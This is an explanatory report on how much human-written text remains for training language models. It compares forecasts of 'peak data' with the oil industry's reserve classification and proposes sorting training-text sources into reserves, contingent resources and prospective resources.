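# Estimating the remaining stock of AI training data with the oil industry's reserve accounting

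## What it means to run out of training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text written by people, and developers have collected most of it from the public web. The stock of such text is finite, but the amount used to train a single model has grown very fast. Since 2022, researchers have published forecasts of the year in which training one model will take the whole stock. These forecasts depend on estimating the size of a stock that nobody can inspect in full. The oil industry has made similar estimates for about a century and has developed reserve accounting, a set of rules for stating how much oil is left in the ground, how much of it is usable, and how certain the figures are.

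### Tokens and pretraining

Before a language model can learn from a text, software splits the text into tokens, short strings of characters that may be a whole word or part of one. In English, a token averages about 0.8 of a word, so a 100,000-word novel comes to roughly 125,000 tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a prominent forecast from the research institute Epoch AI, measures all text in tokens because some languages put no spaces between words, computer code has no clear words, and file size in bytes can vary by orders of magnitude with the compression method. Token counts also depend on how the text is split, but the common methods give similar totals.

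In pretraining, a model learns from text in bulk by predicting the next token in each passage. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it, and almost any text will do. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview (*Ilya Sutskever*) that the main strengths of pretraining are that there is so much data and that developers don't need to think hard about what to include. He described the data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text".

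The worry about running out of text concerns pretraining, which is only one part of a model's training. Developers follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also describes a growing role for learning that happens when someone queries the model.

### Why larger models called for more text

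Until 2022, developers used their growing budgets mainly to build larger models. They were following a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended using a tenfold increase in computing power to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

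Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that advice by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In one of their three analyses they fitted the results to a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would still have, because human writing is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can enlarge the model only by training it on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the balance between model size and data that gives the lowest loss. All three analyses found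 that the two should grow at roughly the same rate, so doubling the parameters calls for about twice as many tokens.

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from projections by Hoffmann and colleagues, which pair a model of 1 billion parameters with 20.2 billion tokens and a model of 1 trillion parameters with 21.2 trillion. If C is the number of operations available for training, the rule gives an optimal dataset of √(20C/6) tokens. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, that is 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times what Gopher was trained on. With the same budget, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher, which is four times as large, scored 60.0%.

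Text now looked as if it could run short. Under the rule, a hundredfold increase in computing power calls for ten times as much text, and the projection for a model with 10 trillion parameters was 216 trillion tokens. That figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest models had about 16 billion parameters.

The rule is now mostly of historical interest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the analysis, mentions later work that found a lower best ratio for better text. But developers have often deliberately gone well above 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run and extra training text can make up for part of what it loses in size. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. Practitioners call this overtraining. It adds to the demand for text because,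 at a fixed training budget, a ratio five times higher means √5, or about 2.2, times as many tokens. Villalobos and colleagues found that dataset sizes grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year across some 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024.

### What counts as high-quality text

Forecasts usually concern "high-quality" text, a phrase with two meanings that often don't apply to the same text. Nicola Jones, in a feature for Nature in December 2024, used it in the everyday sense, for edited and socially acceptable writing of the kind found in books and journalism. Villalobos and colleagues use the definition that matters for an estimate, though they admit it is vague: one dataset is of higher quality than another if training on it produces a better model at a similar dataset size. Establishing this requires training models and comparing them, because reading the text is not enough.

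In 2023, Guilherme Penedo and colleagues showed that models trained on web text could outperform those trained on curated collections if developers removed duplicates and filtered the text carefully. Researchers had long assumed that books, scientific papers and encyclopedias were better training material than scraped web pages. Epoch AI's summary of its revised forecast, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), *Will we run out of data?*, attributes a fivefold increase in the estimated stock of high-quality text to this finding. The estimate rose because researchers learned that they could use more of the web, not because the web had grown fivefold or become better written.

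Filtering still discards a lot of text. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, the best model came from discarding half of a web dataset that had already been cleaned and deduplicated. Adding that half back seemed to help no more than repeating the better half. They conclude that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is usable. The usable share also depends on what the model is for. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, so a developer who wants a model trained heavily on Chinese text faces a shortage that an English-language developer does not. The Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

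### How oil entered the debate

The British entrepreneur Clive Humby said in 2006 that data is the new oil, referring to its value. In 2024, people began using the comparison to argue about scarcity, and they drew opposite conclusions from it.

In their August 2024 TIME essay *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?*, Ferguson and Levin use the history of oil to argue against a shortage. Before the 1973 embargo, they write, oil was cheap and only the easiest deposits were worth exploiting. Higher prices made it profitable to drill deeper and extract oil from shale, and repeated predictions of "peak oil" failed. In their view, AI companies have so far taken only the cheap data. The rest includes paywalled and private records, archives that are about 90% undigitised even at institutions such as the Smithsonian, and information that nobody records, such as the hand movements of surgeons. They argue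 that companies will pay to obtain this data as AI products earn more.

The argument is persuasive on price but weaker on substitution. Shale oil can replace oil from a shallow well, but a language model may learn little from a recording of a surgeon's hands of what it would have learned from a page of prose. When Nature asked Pablo Villalobos about specialised scientific datasets as a replacement for text, he saw some transfer between types of data but was "not very hopeful".

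Four months after the TIME essay, Sutskever drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison in a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He predicted that pretraining in its familiar form would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, while data does not, because "we have but one internet". According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that the field had reached "peak data". A year later, he told Patel that data is "very clearly finite", though he acknowledged that Google's Gemini team seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining.

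As the phrase spread, people used it more loosely. In January 2025 Elon Musk said that AI training had already exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*). This claim is much broader than Sutskever's and hard to reconcile with the undigitised archives.

Other critics reject the comparison itself. In *The Fallacy of Peak Data*, Outsell argues that oil is finite whereas publishers keep producing new text, so content is "renewable like wind". Outsell is a consultancy that advises publishers on selling licences to AI companies, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for using private data, makes a related case in *No, AI hasn't run out of data*. It estimates that AI has so far used less than 0.01% of all data, and that the total doubles every two years.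 That total covers every kind of digital record, most of which nobody would use to teach a model to write.

People do keep writing, but a forecast depends on how fast they add text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that usable web text grows by less than 10% a year, while training datasets grow by a factor of 2.4. Wind is also an odd comparison, because old text remains available as new text is added.

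### A resource that use does not consume

A web page remains available after a developer trains a model on it, unlike a barrel of oil, which is destroyed when an engine burns it. The developer can use the page again for the next model, and competitors can use it at the same time. Web pages do disappear as sites close and links break, but training doesn't cause this. A developer can also train the same model on a page several times, and up to about four passes improve the model almost as much as new text would. For this reason, Our World in Data (2026) counts each item in a training dataset once, however often the model is trained on it.

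Oil analysts divide reserves by yearly production to get the number of years the reserves would last at the present rate. This ratio has no direct counterpart for text, because training on text does not use it up, so there is no yearly production to divide by. If the usable text amounted to twenty times the largest training dataset, a developer could train a model on that much text every year without ever running out.

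Villalobos and colleagues therefore define exhaustion as the point at which a single training run needs the whole usable stock. Growth in the largest dataset brings that point closer. In the same example, if the largest dataset grows by a factor of 2.4 a year and the stock stays constant, the dataset matches the stock after ln 20 / ln 2.4, or about 3.4 years. If the stock grows by 10% a year, this takes 3.8 years. A stock ten times as large would delay exhaustion by only 2.6 years, which agrees with Villalobos's remark to Nature that a tenfold increase adds "around three years". Slower growth in demand delays it much more. If datasets grow by half each year and the stock stays constant, the twentyfold margin lasts 7.4 years.

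After the lines cross, all the text remains available, and developers can go on building larger models with it. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, D has reached its limit, so the third term no longer shrinks, and a larger N can reduce only the second. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers could still gain the equivalent of about two further orders of magnitude of computing power in this way before progress levelled off. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the forecast, told the Associated Press that developers who hit the limit "can't really scale up" their models efficiently any more (Fortune, 2024). Unlike a declining oil field, which yields less each year, a fully used stock of text yields as much as before, though developers had counted on more.

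### What exists, what is recoverable and what is a reserve

Much of the disagreement over peak data is between people who are counting different things. The oil industry separates the oil that a field contains, the part that wells can bring to the surface, and the part that counts as reserves, which is oil that a company has discovered, can recover, expects to sell at a profit and has not yet produced at a stated date. Higher prices after 1973 turned oil that was already in the ground into reserves. The same divisions work for text. Unscanned letters in an archive are part of the text that exists. They become recoverable when someone can turn the handwriting into accurate text that improves a model, and they would count as reserves only if a developer also had permission to use them and found them worth the cost. Ferguson and Levin write of "proven reserves" of data far larger than anything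 used so far, but most of what they list has passed none of these tests. OpenMined's 99.99% measures what exists, while Musk's claim, read generously, describes the cheap and public part of what is recoverable.

Published forecasts mostly reduce all this to one total and one date. Would forecasters be more accurate, or at least more honest about their uncertainty, if they accounted for text the way oil companies account for oil? And at which steps does that method fail because training on text, unlike burning oil, doesn't use it up?

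## Measuring how much text exists

Reserve accounting for text starts by estimating the text in place, meaning all the text in a source before any test of quality, permission or cost. The best-known estimate comes from the 2024 version of the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues. They estimate that the indexed web, the pages that search engines list, contains 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, a sixteenfold range.

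### Pages multiplied by length

They calculate the stock, S, with a short formula:

S = N × B × T × (1 + g)ᵗ

N is the number of pages in the index, B is the average number of bytes of plain text on a page, T is the number of tokens per byte, g is the yearly growth rate and t is the number of years since 2024. A byte is a unit of computer storage that holds one letter of English text. For N they use 250 billion, their estimate for Google's index. For B they use 7,000 bytes, or about 1,400 words, which they derive from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives copies away. A token takes up about 4 bytes. In 2024 itself the growth term equals 1, so the stock is:

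250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 = 437.5 trillion tokens

The published median is higher because it comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew each input at random from a range of plausible values and multiplied the draws together. The paper does not explain why the median came out at 510 trillion, but lopsided ranges are the likely reason. The top of the page-count range, 1,200 billion, is almost five times the central figure, but the central figure is only two and a half times the bottom, 100 billion. Token length ranges from 2 to 5 bytes. Using 2 bytes doubles the number of tokens, while using 5 reduces it by only a fifth. Replacing the central figures with the geometric means of these ranges' endpoints would give a total of about 775 trillion, and the published median lies between that and the total from the central figures.

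Errors in the inputs multiply too, but the error in the page count matters most. If the inputs vary independently, it accounts for almost nine-tenths of the variance in the logarithm of the total. Measuring page length perfectly would hardly narrow the result, because its range is only 6,100 to 8,200 bytes.

Petroleum engineers make the same kind of calculation, called the volumetric method, for fields that have produced little or no oil. They multiply the volume of the rock by its porosity (the share of the rock that is pore space) and by the oil saturation (the share of the pore space that oil fills). A hundred million cubic metres of rock with 20% porosity and 70% saturation holds 14 million cubic metres of oil. If all three inputs are 20% too high, the answer is 73% too high. Engineers can measure porosity on rock samples from a well, but they often have to infer the extent of the rock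 from seismic surveys, just as Villalobos and colleagues can measure the length of a page but have to infer the number of pages. Once a field is producing, engineers can check their estimate against the fall in its pressure, which indicates how much oil it held at the start. Training offers no similar check because it doesn't use up the stock of text.

### The whole web, images and video

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated four other stocks. All the figures below are in trillions of tokens, before any adjustment for quality.

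| Stock | Central estimate | 95% range | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 | Distinct pages in the archive and their length |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 | Pages in Google's index and their length |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 | Internet users and how much they write |
| Images | 300 | none given | Photographs taken in ten years |
| Video | 1,350 | none given | Ten years of YouTube uploads |

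A second method estimates the text on the whole web from the number of internet users. Villalobos and colleagues use user statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They assume that the average user has always written the same amount, so they scale the 2024 figure by the number of internet users in each year and add up the years. The total includes text that search engines cannot reach, such as most posts on Facebook, so they treat it as an upper bound for the indexed web.

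The estimate that includes text hidden from search engines has a much narrower range than the one for the indexed web, although its inputs are no more reliable. It relies on dividing each platform's text by that platform's share of web traffic, which gave a total of 3,000 trillion tokens from Facebook's figures and 140 trillion from Reddit's. The calculation for messaging apps also contains a mistake. It converts an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 words per token the message would be about 7 tokens long. Correcting this raises the yearly output of Meta's messaging apps from 165 trillion tokens to about 260 trillion.

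To compare pictures with text, the estimate counts each image as 30 tokens. One study found that an image carries at least as much information as about three tokens, while the software that prepares images for a model often uses hundreds of tokens per image. Thirty is the geometric mean of 3 and 300. Either end would be defensible, so the stock of images could be 30 trillion tokens or 3,000 trillion. The calculation also starts from all the photographs people take, many of which they never publish.

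The video figure is also inconsistent with the stated rate of 30 tokens per second. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. At that rate, ten years of uploads come to about 280 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. Dividing 280 trillion by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic gives about 4,000 trillion tokens for all video, three times the figure in the table. The table's figure fits a rate of 10 tokens per second. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that most of the useful information may be in the speech, which cannot exceed 4 or 5 tokens per second. None of these conversions measures how much a language model would learn about writing from a picture.

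Villalobos and colleagues base their forecast on the indexed web alone. They keep only the usable 10% to 40% of the text, then multiply it by between 2 and 5 to allow for repeated training. A fifth of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and multiplying by three gives their published total of about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. These are effective tokens, the number of fresh tokens that would train a model as well as the repeated text does.

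### Counting pages through search results

Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages in Google's index, which Villalobos and colleagues estimated from word frequencies. They chose 100 words, ranging from common to rare, and measured the share of pages containing each one in RefinedWeb, a cleaned dataset made from Common Crawl. They then looked up how many results Google reported for each word. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should contain 250 billion pages. The estimates varied widely from word to word, with a median of 250 billion pages and a mean of 330 billion.

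Averaging over many words reduces random error, but it cannot remove an error that affects every word. Google's result counts may contain such an error. Villalobos and colleagues took them from Google's search API, and the counts on Google's ordinary search page are about half as large for the same words. Using the smaller counts would cut the central estimate from 440 trillion tokens to about 220 trillion. A 2024 article by C. Shepard, which they list among their references, puts the index at 400 billion documents, which would contain 700 trillion tokens at the same average document length. Google also leaves some of the pages it visits out of its index. Villalobos and colleagues expect the size of the index to match that of the indexed web only to within a factor of two to five.

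### Common Crawl as a sample

The estimate uses Common Crawl for both the average page length and the word frequencies. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the archive is representative of the indexed web, partly because its staff aim to make it so. In the presentation *Common Crawl*, Nagel (2023), one of its engineers, describes the archive as "sample crawls, not a comprehensive crawl". The crawler chooses pages partly by how central their sites are in the network of links, and it cuts off very long files.

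Researchers at the organisation have begun to measure what the crawler misses. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) adapts a method that ecologists use to count animals by catching, releasing and recatching them. Suppose each crawl captures a share c of the sites that exist, and a share α of sites survives from one crawl to the next. The share of one crawl's sites that reappears k crawls later is then c × αᵏ. Comparing pairs of crawls with different gaps between them gives both c and α, and dividing the number of sites in a crawl by c gives the total number of sites.

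This method could estimate the size of the web without Google's result counts, but the simple version doesn't fit the data. Paris and colleagues had to divide the web into a lasting core of well-linked sites, which every crawl captures, and a changing remainder. The core makes up a larger share of any one crawl than of the web. Ecologists face the same problem when easily caught animals turn up repeatedly and make the population look smaller than it is. The Common Crawl analysis covers whole domains, not single pages, so it does not yet provide a better value for N.

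Common Crawl advertises over 300 billion pages, but that figure includes repeat captures of the same page. In 2023 Nagel reported 240 billion captures of 70 billion distinct addresses. The table's 130 trillion tokens correspond to 75 billion addresses at 7,000 bytes each. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) announced the latest crawl in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*. It contains 2.14 billion pages, about 700 million of them at addresses the crawler had never visited. Seven crawls between November 2025 and August 2026 added an average of about 650 million new addresses each. If every crawl since early 2024 added that many, the archive now covers a little over 90 billion addresses, or about 160 trillion tokens.

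### Additions and losses

The evidence on the growth rate, g, is mixed. The text on an average page in Common Crawl has grown by 2% to 4% a year since 2013, and the number of internet users has grown at a similar rate. Internet traffic grew by 24% in 2016, but most traffic comes from people reading and watching. Google's index, estimated from result counts, showed no lasting growth over about a decade. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a range of 0% to 10% a year.

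One of their explanations for the flat index is that new pages may only have replaced those lost to link rot, which happens when sites close, move or fail. The studies they cite found that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Half of all links would be dead after 34 years at the lowest rate and after four years at the highest. Google may also have kept its index at a fixed size to save money, in which case the size of the index is a poor measure of the web's growth.

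Link rot matters less to a developer who has kept copies. A page that disappeared in 2019 is missing from Google's index but may still be in an old crawl that a developer can train on. The formula uses a single growth rate and doesn't distinguish between the live web, which a search index measures, and archives, which accumulate pages over time.

Recent crawls find fewer new addresses than earlier ones. Common Crawl reported 1.4 billion in its crawl of late 2020 and 1 billion in the summer of 2021. Its *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 783 million, the most in any of the recent crawls. This is weak evidence that the web is growing more slowly, because the recent crawls are smaller, earlier crawls were sometimes further apart, and an address new to the crawler may hold an old page.

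Some sites have lost contributors. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, new questions fell from more than 200,000 a month to fewer than 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026, *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了*). The article also describes a study of 24,304 active contributors, in which the most skilled were more likely to leave. Contributions fell by about 35%, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 19.9% to 25.7%.

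The volume of text involved is tiny. If a question and its answers run to 1,000 tokens, 150,000 fewer questions a month means about 2 billion fewer new tokens a year, on a web of some 500 trillion. Developers lose recent, checked answers about new software, but a token count does not show whether text is recent or has been checked.

### Pages written by AI

Villalobos and colleagues excluded AI-written text from their estimate based on internet users, but a count of the pages in Google's index includes it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year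 after that.

Software that detects AI writing sometimes flags human writing and misses AI writing, and its accuracy varies by language and type of site. One detector caught only about 15% of the AI-written text in languages other than English. To correct for these errors, Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors with a statistical model that estimates their error rates from texts of known origin and from pages published before 2022. Some error seems to remain, since their corrected estimates of the AI-written share in 2019, when language models wrote hardly any of the web, range from 0.8% to 4.9% depending on how well connected the sites are.

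Other estimates are much higher, partly because some cover only new pages. Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, cite a finding by the marketing-software company Ahrefs that 74.2% of newly published pages contained some AI-generated material. This can be consistent with a 24% share among all pages, since most pages are older. They also cite an estimate that AI wrote or edited 30% to 40% of all active web text in 2025. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the lower figure for 2026 from Visokay and colleagues, which is more credible because they used a large random sample and corrected for detector errors.

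Removing every page that contains AI text would reduce 510 trillion tokens to about 390 trillion, assuming those pages are of average length. The true reduction is smaller, because many of the pages contain human writing that AI only edited. Both reductions are small compared with the sixteenfold range of uncertainty. The effect on growth is more serious. If the share of pages with AI text rises from 16% to 24% in a year, the total number of pages has to grow by about 10% to keep the number without AI text constant, and 10% is the highest growth rate that Villalobos and colleagues allow for. The number of pages on the live web written entirely by people may therefore already be falling.

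AI-generated text appears on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, but on only 11.6% of pages on the most central ones. Crawls from before 2022 contain very little of it, so an estimator can count the older human-written text with some confidence and has to rely on detectors mainly for later text.

### How much text each language has

A global total can hide a shortage in a particular language. Stan reported that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, a figure from the survey company W3Techs. But W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts websites, so a site with one page weighs as much as a site with a million. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, puts Chinese at 19% of all web pages as of April 2026 and English at 20%.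 On the million most visited sites, it puts Chinese at only 2.8%. OBDILCI attributes the gap to traffic and to rankings of popular sites that favour European languages.

If these percentages also held for tokens, the indexed web would contain either about 7 trillion or about 97 trillion tokens of Chinese. The choice of source also affects the global estimate. English makes up about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if its true share of the web is 20%, their total could be too low by a factor of up to 2.25.

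The Chinese shortage may still be real for the developers who report it. Stan notes that WeChat and Douyin, two of China's largest platforms, do not share their data with outside companies. Text on these platforms counts toward the total that exists, but outside developers cannot train on it.

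## Sorting data into reserves and resources

An oil company that has found a field but has no permission to drill there cannot count the oil as reserves. It reports the oil as contingent resources, a class for known quantities that can't be developed until some condition is met. Outside developers likewise know that the text on WeChat and Douyin exists but don't have permission to use it. Published forecasts have no class for such text, so they either count it in the stock or leave it out.

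The classes come from the *Petroleum Resources Management System* (PRMS, 2018), which the Society of Petroleum Engineers sponsors with six other professional bodies. A sub-committee is preparing a 2028 update that will keep the core structure, according to a presentation by sub-committee co-chair Acuña.

### Two axes

Evaluators place each quantity of oil on a chart with two axes. The vertical axis is the chance of commerciality, the probability that a project will reach commercial production. The horizontal axis is the range of uncertainty in how much oil the project would recover if it did. The two can vary separately, so a company may be certain to develop a field whose yield it knows only to within a factor of two, or may know a field's contents precisely but have little chance of getting a permit.

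The vertical axis separates the main classes:

| Class | Contents | Sub-classes, most mature first |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Oil that companies had already recovered by the stated date | None |
| Reserves | Known oil that a committed, commercial project will recover | On production; approved for development; justified for development |
| Contingent resources | Known oil that a project could recover if some unmet condition were satisfied | Development pending; on hold; unclarified; not viable |
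| Prospective resources | Oil that a project might recover from deposits nobody has yet discovered | Prospect; lead; play |
| Unrecoverable | Oil, discovered or not, that no currently defined project could recover | None |

For a deposit that nobody has drilled, the chance of commerciality is the product of two probabilities:

Pc = Pg × Pd

Pg is the chance of discovery, or the chance that the deposit turns out to hold a significant quantity of oil. Pd is the chance that a company will develop the deposit once someone has discovered it. The chance of commerciality, Pc, is the product of the two, so if Pg is 30% and Pd is 50%, Pc is 15%. Contingent resources have already been discovered, so their Pc equals Pd. Reserves need a high degree of certainty, though the PRMS sets no exact percentage.

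On the horizontal axis, evaluators give low, best and high estimates. Actual recovery should have a 90% chance of equaling or exceeding the low estimate, a 50% chance for the best and a 10% chance for the high. For reserves, these estimates are called 1P (proved), 2P (proved plus probable) and 3P (proved plus probable plus possible). The matching estimates are 1C to 3C for contingent resources and 1U to 3U for prospective resources.

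Evaluators have to treat the axes separately. A project that lacks a necessary permit is contingent at all three levels, so a company may not put the project's low estimate in one class and its high estimate in another. The company also may not record the oil as "possible reserves" to show that the permit is in doubt, because "possible" describes doubt about the quantity.

### The tests for reserves

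To count as reserves, oil must be discovered, recoverable, commercial and remaining. It counts as discovered only when tests, samples or measurements from at least one exploratory well have established that there is a significant quantity of potentially recoverable oil.

The commercial test is the most demanding. The company must commit itself to the project and meet seven conditions:

- a technically mature and feasible development plan
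- funding that is in place or very likely
- a reasonable timetable
- an expected return that meets the company's investment criteria
- a market for the output
- production and transport facilities, or the means to obtain them
- legal, contractual, environmental and government approvals that are in place or on the way, with social and economic concerns resolved

The PRMS recommends five years as the benchmark for starting development, though a company can justify a longer wait. If the company no longer reasonably expects to carry out the project, it must move the oil back to contingent resources. The company normally runs the economic test on its best estimate and may not rely on the high estimate alone.

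These conditions make sense only for a project, because a layer of rock has no budget, timetable or permit. Companies can also apply several projects to the same rock. Suppose a field contains 1,000 million barrels. Existing wells will recover 300 million, which are reserves. A plan to inject water would recover another 100 million but still lacks approval, so those barrels are contingent. The other 600 million are unrecoverable until someone defines a feasible project for them. The field as a whole therefore doesn't belong to a single class, and neither do "the web" or "the world's books" as sources of training data.

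### The stricter US rule

Companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, must use a narrower definition of proved reserves. The definition, in *Financial accounting and reporting for oil and gas producing activities* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), covers quantities that a company can estimate with "reasonable certainty" to be economic to produce. The PRMS uses the same phrase and the same 90% threshold.

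The PRMS lets a company use its own forecasts of prices and costs, while the US rule requires it to assume existing economic conditions, operating methods and regulations. Under the US rule, unless a contract fixes the price, the company must use the average of the prices on the first day of each of the previous twelve months. It must also leave out oil that it cannot produce before its licence expires, unless renewal is reasonably certain. Undrilled sites count only if the company has adopted a plan to drill them within five years, unless special circumstances justify a longer period.

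Reasonable certainty also implies that, as more data arrive, the estimate of what the field will ultimately yield should be much more likely to rise or stay the same than to fall. A company whose proved reserves keep shrinking for reasons other than production has probably been misapplying the rule.

Under SEC staff guidance (2017), if management has decided to develop only part of a resource, the rest is not proved until management decides to develop it too.

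### Shell's downgrade

In January 2004, Shell moved 3.9 billion barrels of oil equivalent, a unit that also counts natural gas by its energy content, out of its proved reserves. PE Media Network's *Shell not sure of itself* (2004) reported that this was a fifth of the total and the largest such reclassification ever. The share price fell sharply. By late May the reduction had reached 4.47 billion barrels, or 23%. Shell told investors that the change "does not fundamentally affect the volumes in place", according to Dawn's *Shell profits slump 33pc in 4th quarter* (2004). But investors had relied on the figure for reserves, so the statement did not address what had gone wrong.

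The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004) describes how the figure became so large. In 1997 Shell booked more than 550 million barrels as proved at Gorgon, an undeveloped gas field off Australia. A prospective buyer had shown interest, but Shell had no sales contract, no firm development plan and no final investment decision. None of its partners had booked any proved reserves there. When further work in 1999 indicated more gas at Gorgon, Shell didn't book the additional gas because there was no market for it, but it kept the original booking.

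In Nigeria, Shell's proved reserves depended on output rising enough to extract the oil before a licence expired. In Oman, they depended on holding output steady until 2012, even though it was already falling steeply. Australia, Nigeria and Oman accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the overstatement, depending on the year. Much of the problem was missing markets, licences and commitments, which a geological survey would not have revealed.

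Shell also had a motive to overstate its reserves, because investors watch the reserves replacement ratio, which compares a company's additions to proved reserves with its production. Shell had reported 100% for 1998 to 2002, and the corrected figure was about 80%. Its internal guidelines had allowed it to book proved reserves in new regions without an existing market or a commitment to develop. The only reserves auditor for its worldwide operations was a retired engineer who worked part-time and reported to the managers he audited.

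The correction cut Shell's reported measure of future cash flows by about $6.6 billion. The group's chairman and the head of exploration and production resigned at the boards' request, and Shell paid a $120 million US penalty without admitting or denying the findings. In 2010 the SEC began distributing about $113.5 million from the settlement to more than 84,000 recipients (NYU SEED, *SEC Announces $113.5 Million Distribution in Royal Dutch Shell Fair Fund*, 2010).

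An AI developer that counted every book it hoped to license as reserves would repeat Shell's mistake with the Gorgon gas field. Most claims that data is abundant count this way, and no regulator requires developers to use a common definition of reserves.

### Carrying the classes beyond oil

People already use the PRMS for resources other than petroleum. In *Extension of PRMS Principles to Non-Hydrocarbon/Non-Traditional Situations* (2022), the Society of Petroleum Engineers accepts its use for helium, lithium in underground brines and geothermal heat, provided users make clear that these fall outside the system's formal scope. It reasons that companies find, evaluate and exploit them in much the same way as oil.

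A related system, the SRMS, classifies underground space for storing carbon dioxide. Its classes align with those of the PRMS, according to the *2025 SRMS Update* in JPT, the society's journal, so the classes can work even when nothing is being extracted. But once one company fills pore space, another can't use it, and in that respect pore space resembles oil more than text.

Existing schemes for sorting data have other purposes. *From Big Data to Valued Data* rates research datasets by the time that went into them, their scale and their accessibility, to help funders decide which to support. The Open Data Institute's *A data for AI taxonomy* groups data by its role in building AI, such as examples used to adapt a finished model to a specialised task. The first scheme's accessibility criterion overlaps with the chance of commerciality, but neither scheme separates text that exists from text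 that a particular developer can recover and has committed to using. There seems to be no earlier proposal to sort training data into PRMS classes, so the mapping below is this report's own. It lies outside the formal scope of the PRMS.

### A project for text

A text project needs a named developer with a pipeline, a budget and rights to use the text. The pipeline is the software that collects, cleans and filters it. The budget covers collection, any payment to owners and the computing power for training. The rights include permission under copyright, privacy law and contracts with the sites or archives that hold the text.

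The tests for discovery and recovery are easy to apply to data. A source counts as discovered when someone has sampled it and found a significant amount of text that could improve a model. The text is recoverable if a pipeline can turn it into clean tokens.

Most of the commercial conditions also have a counterpart. A plan is mature if the developer has run its pipeline on part of the source and trained a trial model on the result. The return is the improvement in the model, weighed against the cost of the text. Developers mostly use text themselves rather than resell it, so the market condition becomes a requirement that the developer is planning a model that will use the text.

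Oil companies subtract barrels from reserves as they produce them, but a training run leaves the text intact. A developer should therefore keep a corpus in reserves after using it, as long as it still has a copy and the right to train on it. It can record separately how much it has already used. An oil company adds past production to reserves to work out its ultimate recovery, but a developer that added used text to its reserves would count the same text twice.

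The five-year benchmark is also too long. If the largest training dataset kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, it would be about 80 times as large after five years. Text that became available only then might come too late to prevent a shortage forecast within three or four years. A benchmark of one or two years would suit text better, since demand would grow by a factor of 2.4 in one year or 5.8 in two.

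### Five kinds of text

| Text | Class | Likely sub-class |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web corpus already in use | Reserves | On production |
| Web text that present filters reject | Mostly unrecoverable | Development pending for any part in a serious trial |
| In-copyright books without a licence | Contingent resources | Development pending or on hold |
| Private messages | Contingent resources; unrecoverable if the developer cannot read them | Development not viable |
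| Undigitised archives | Contingent resources if someone has sampled them; otherwise prospective | Development unclarified; lead or play |

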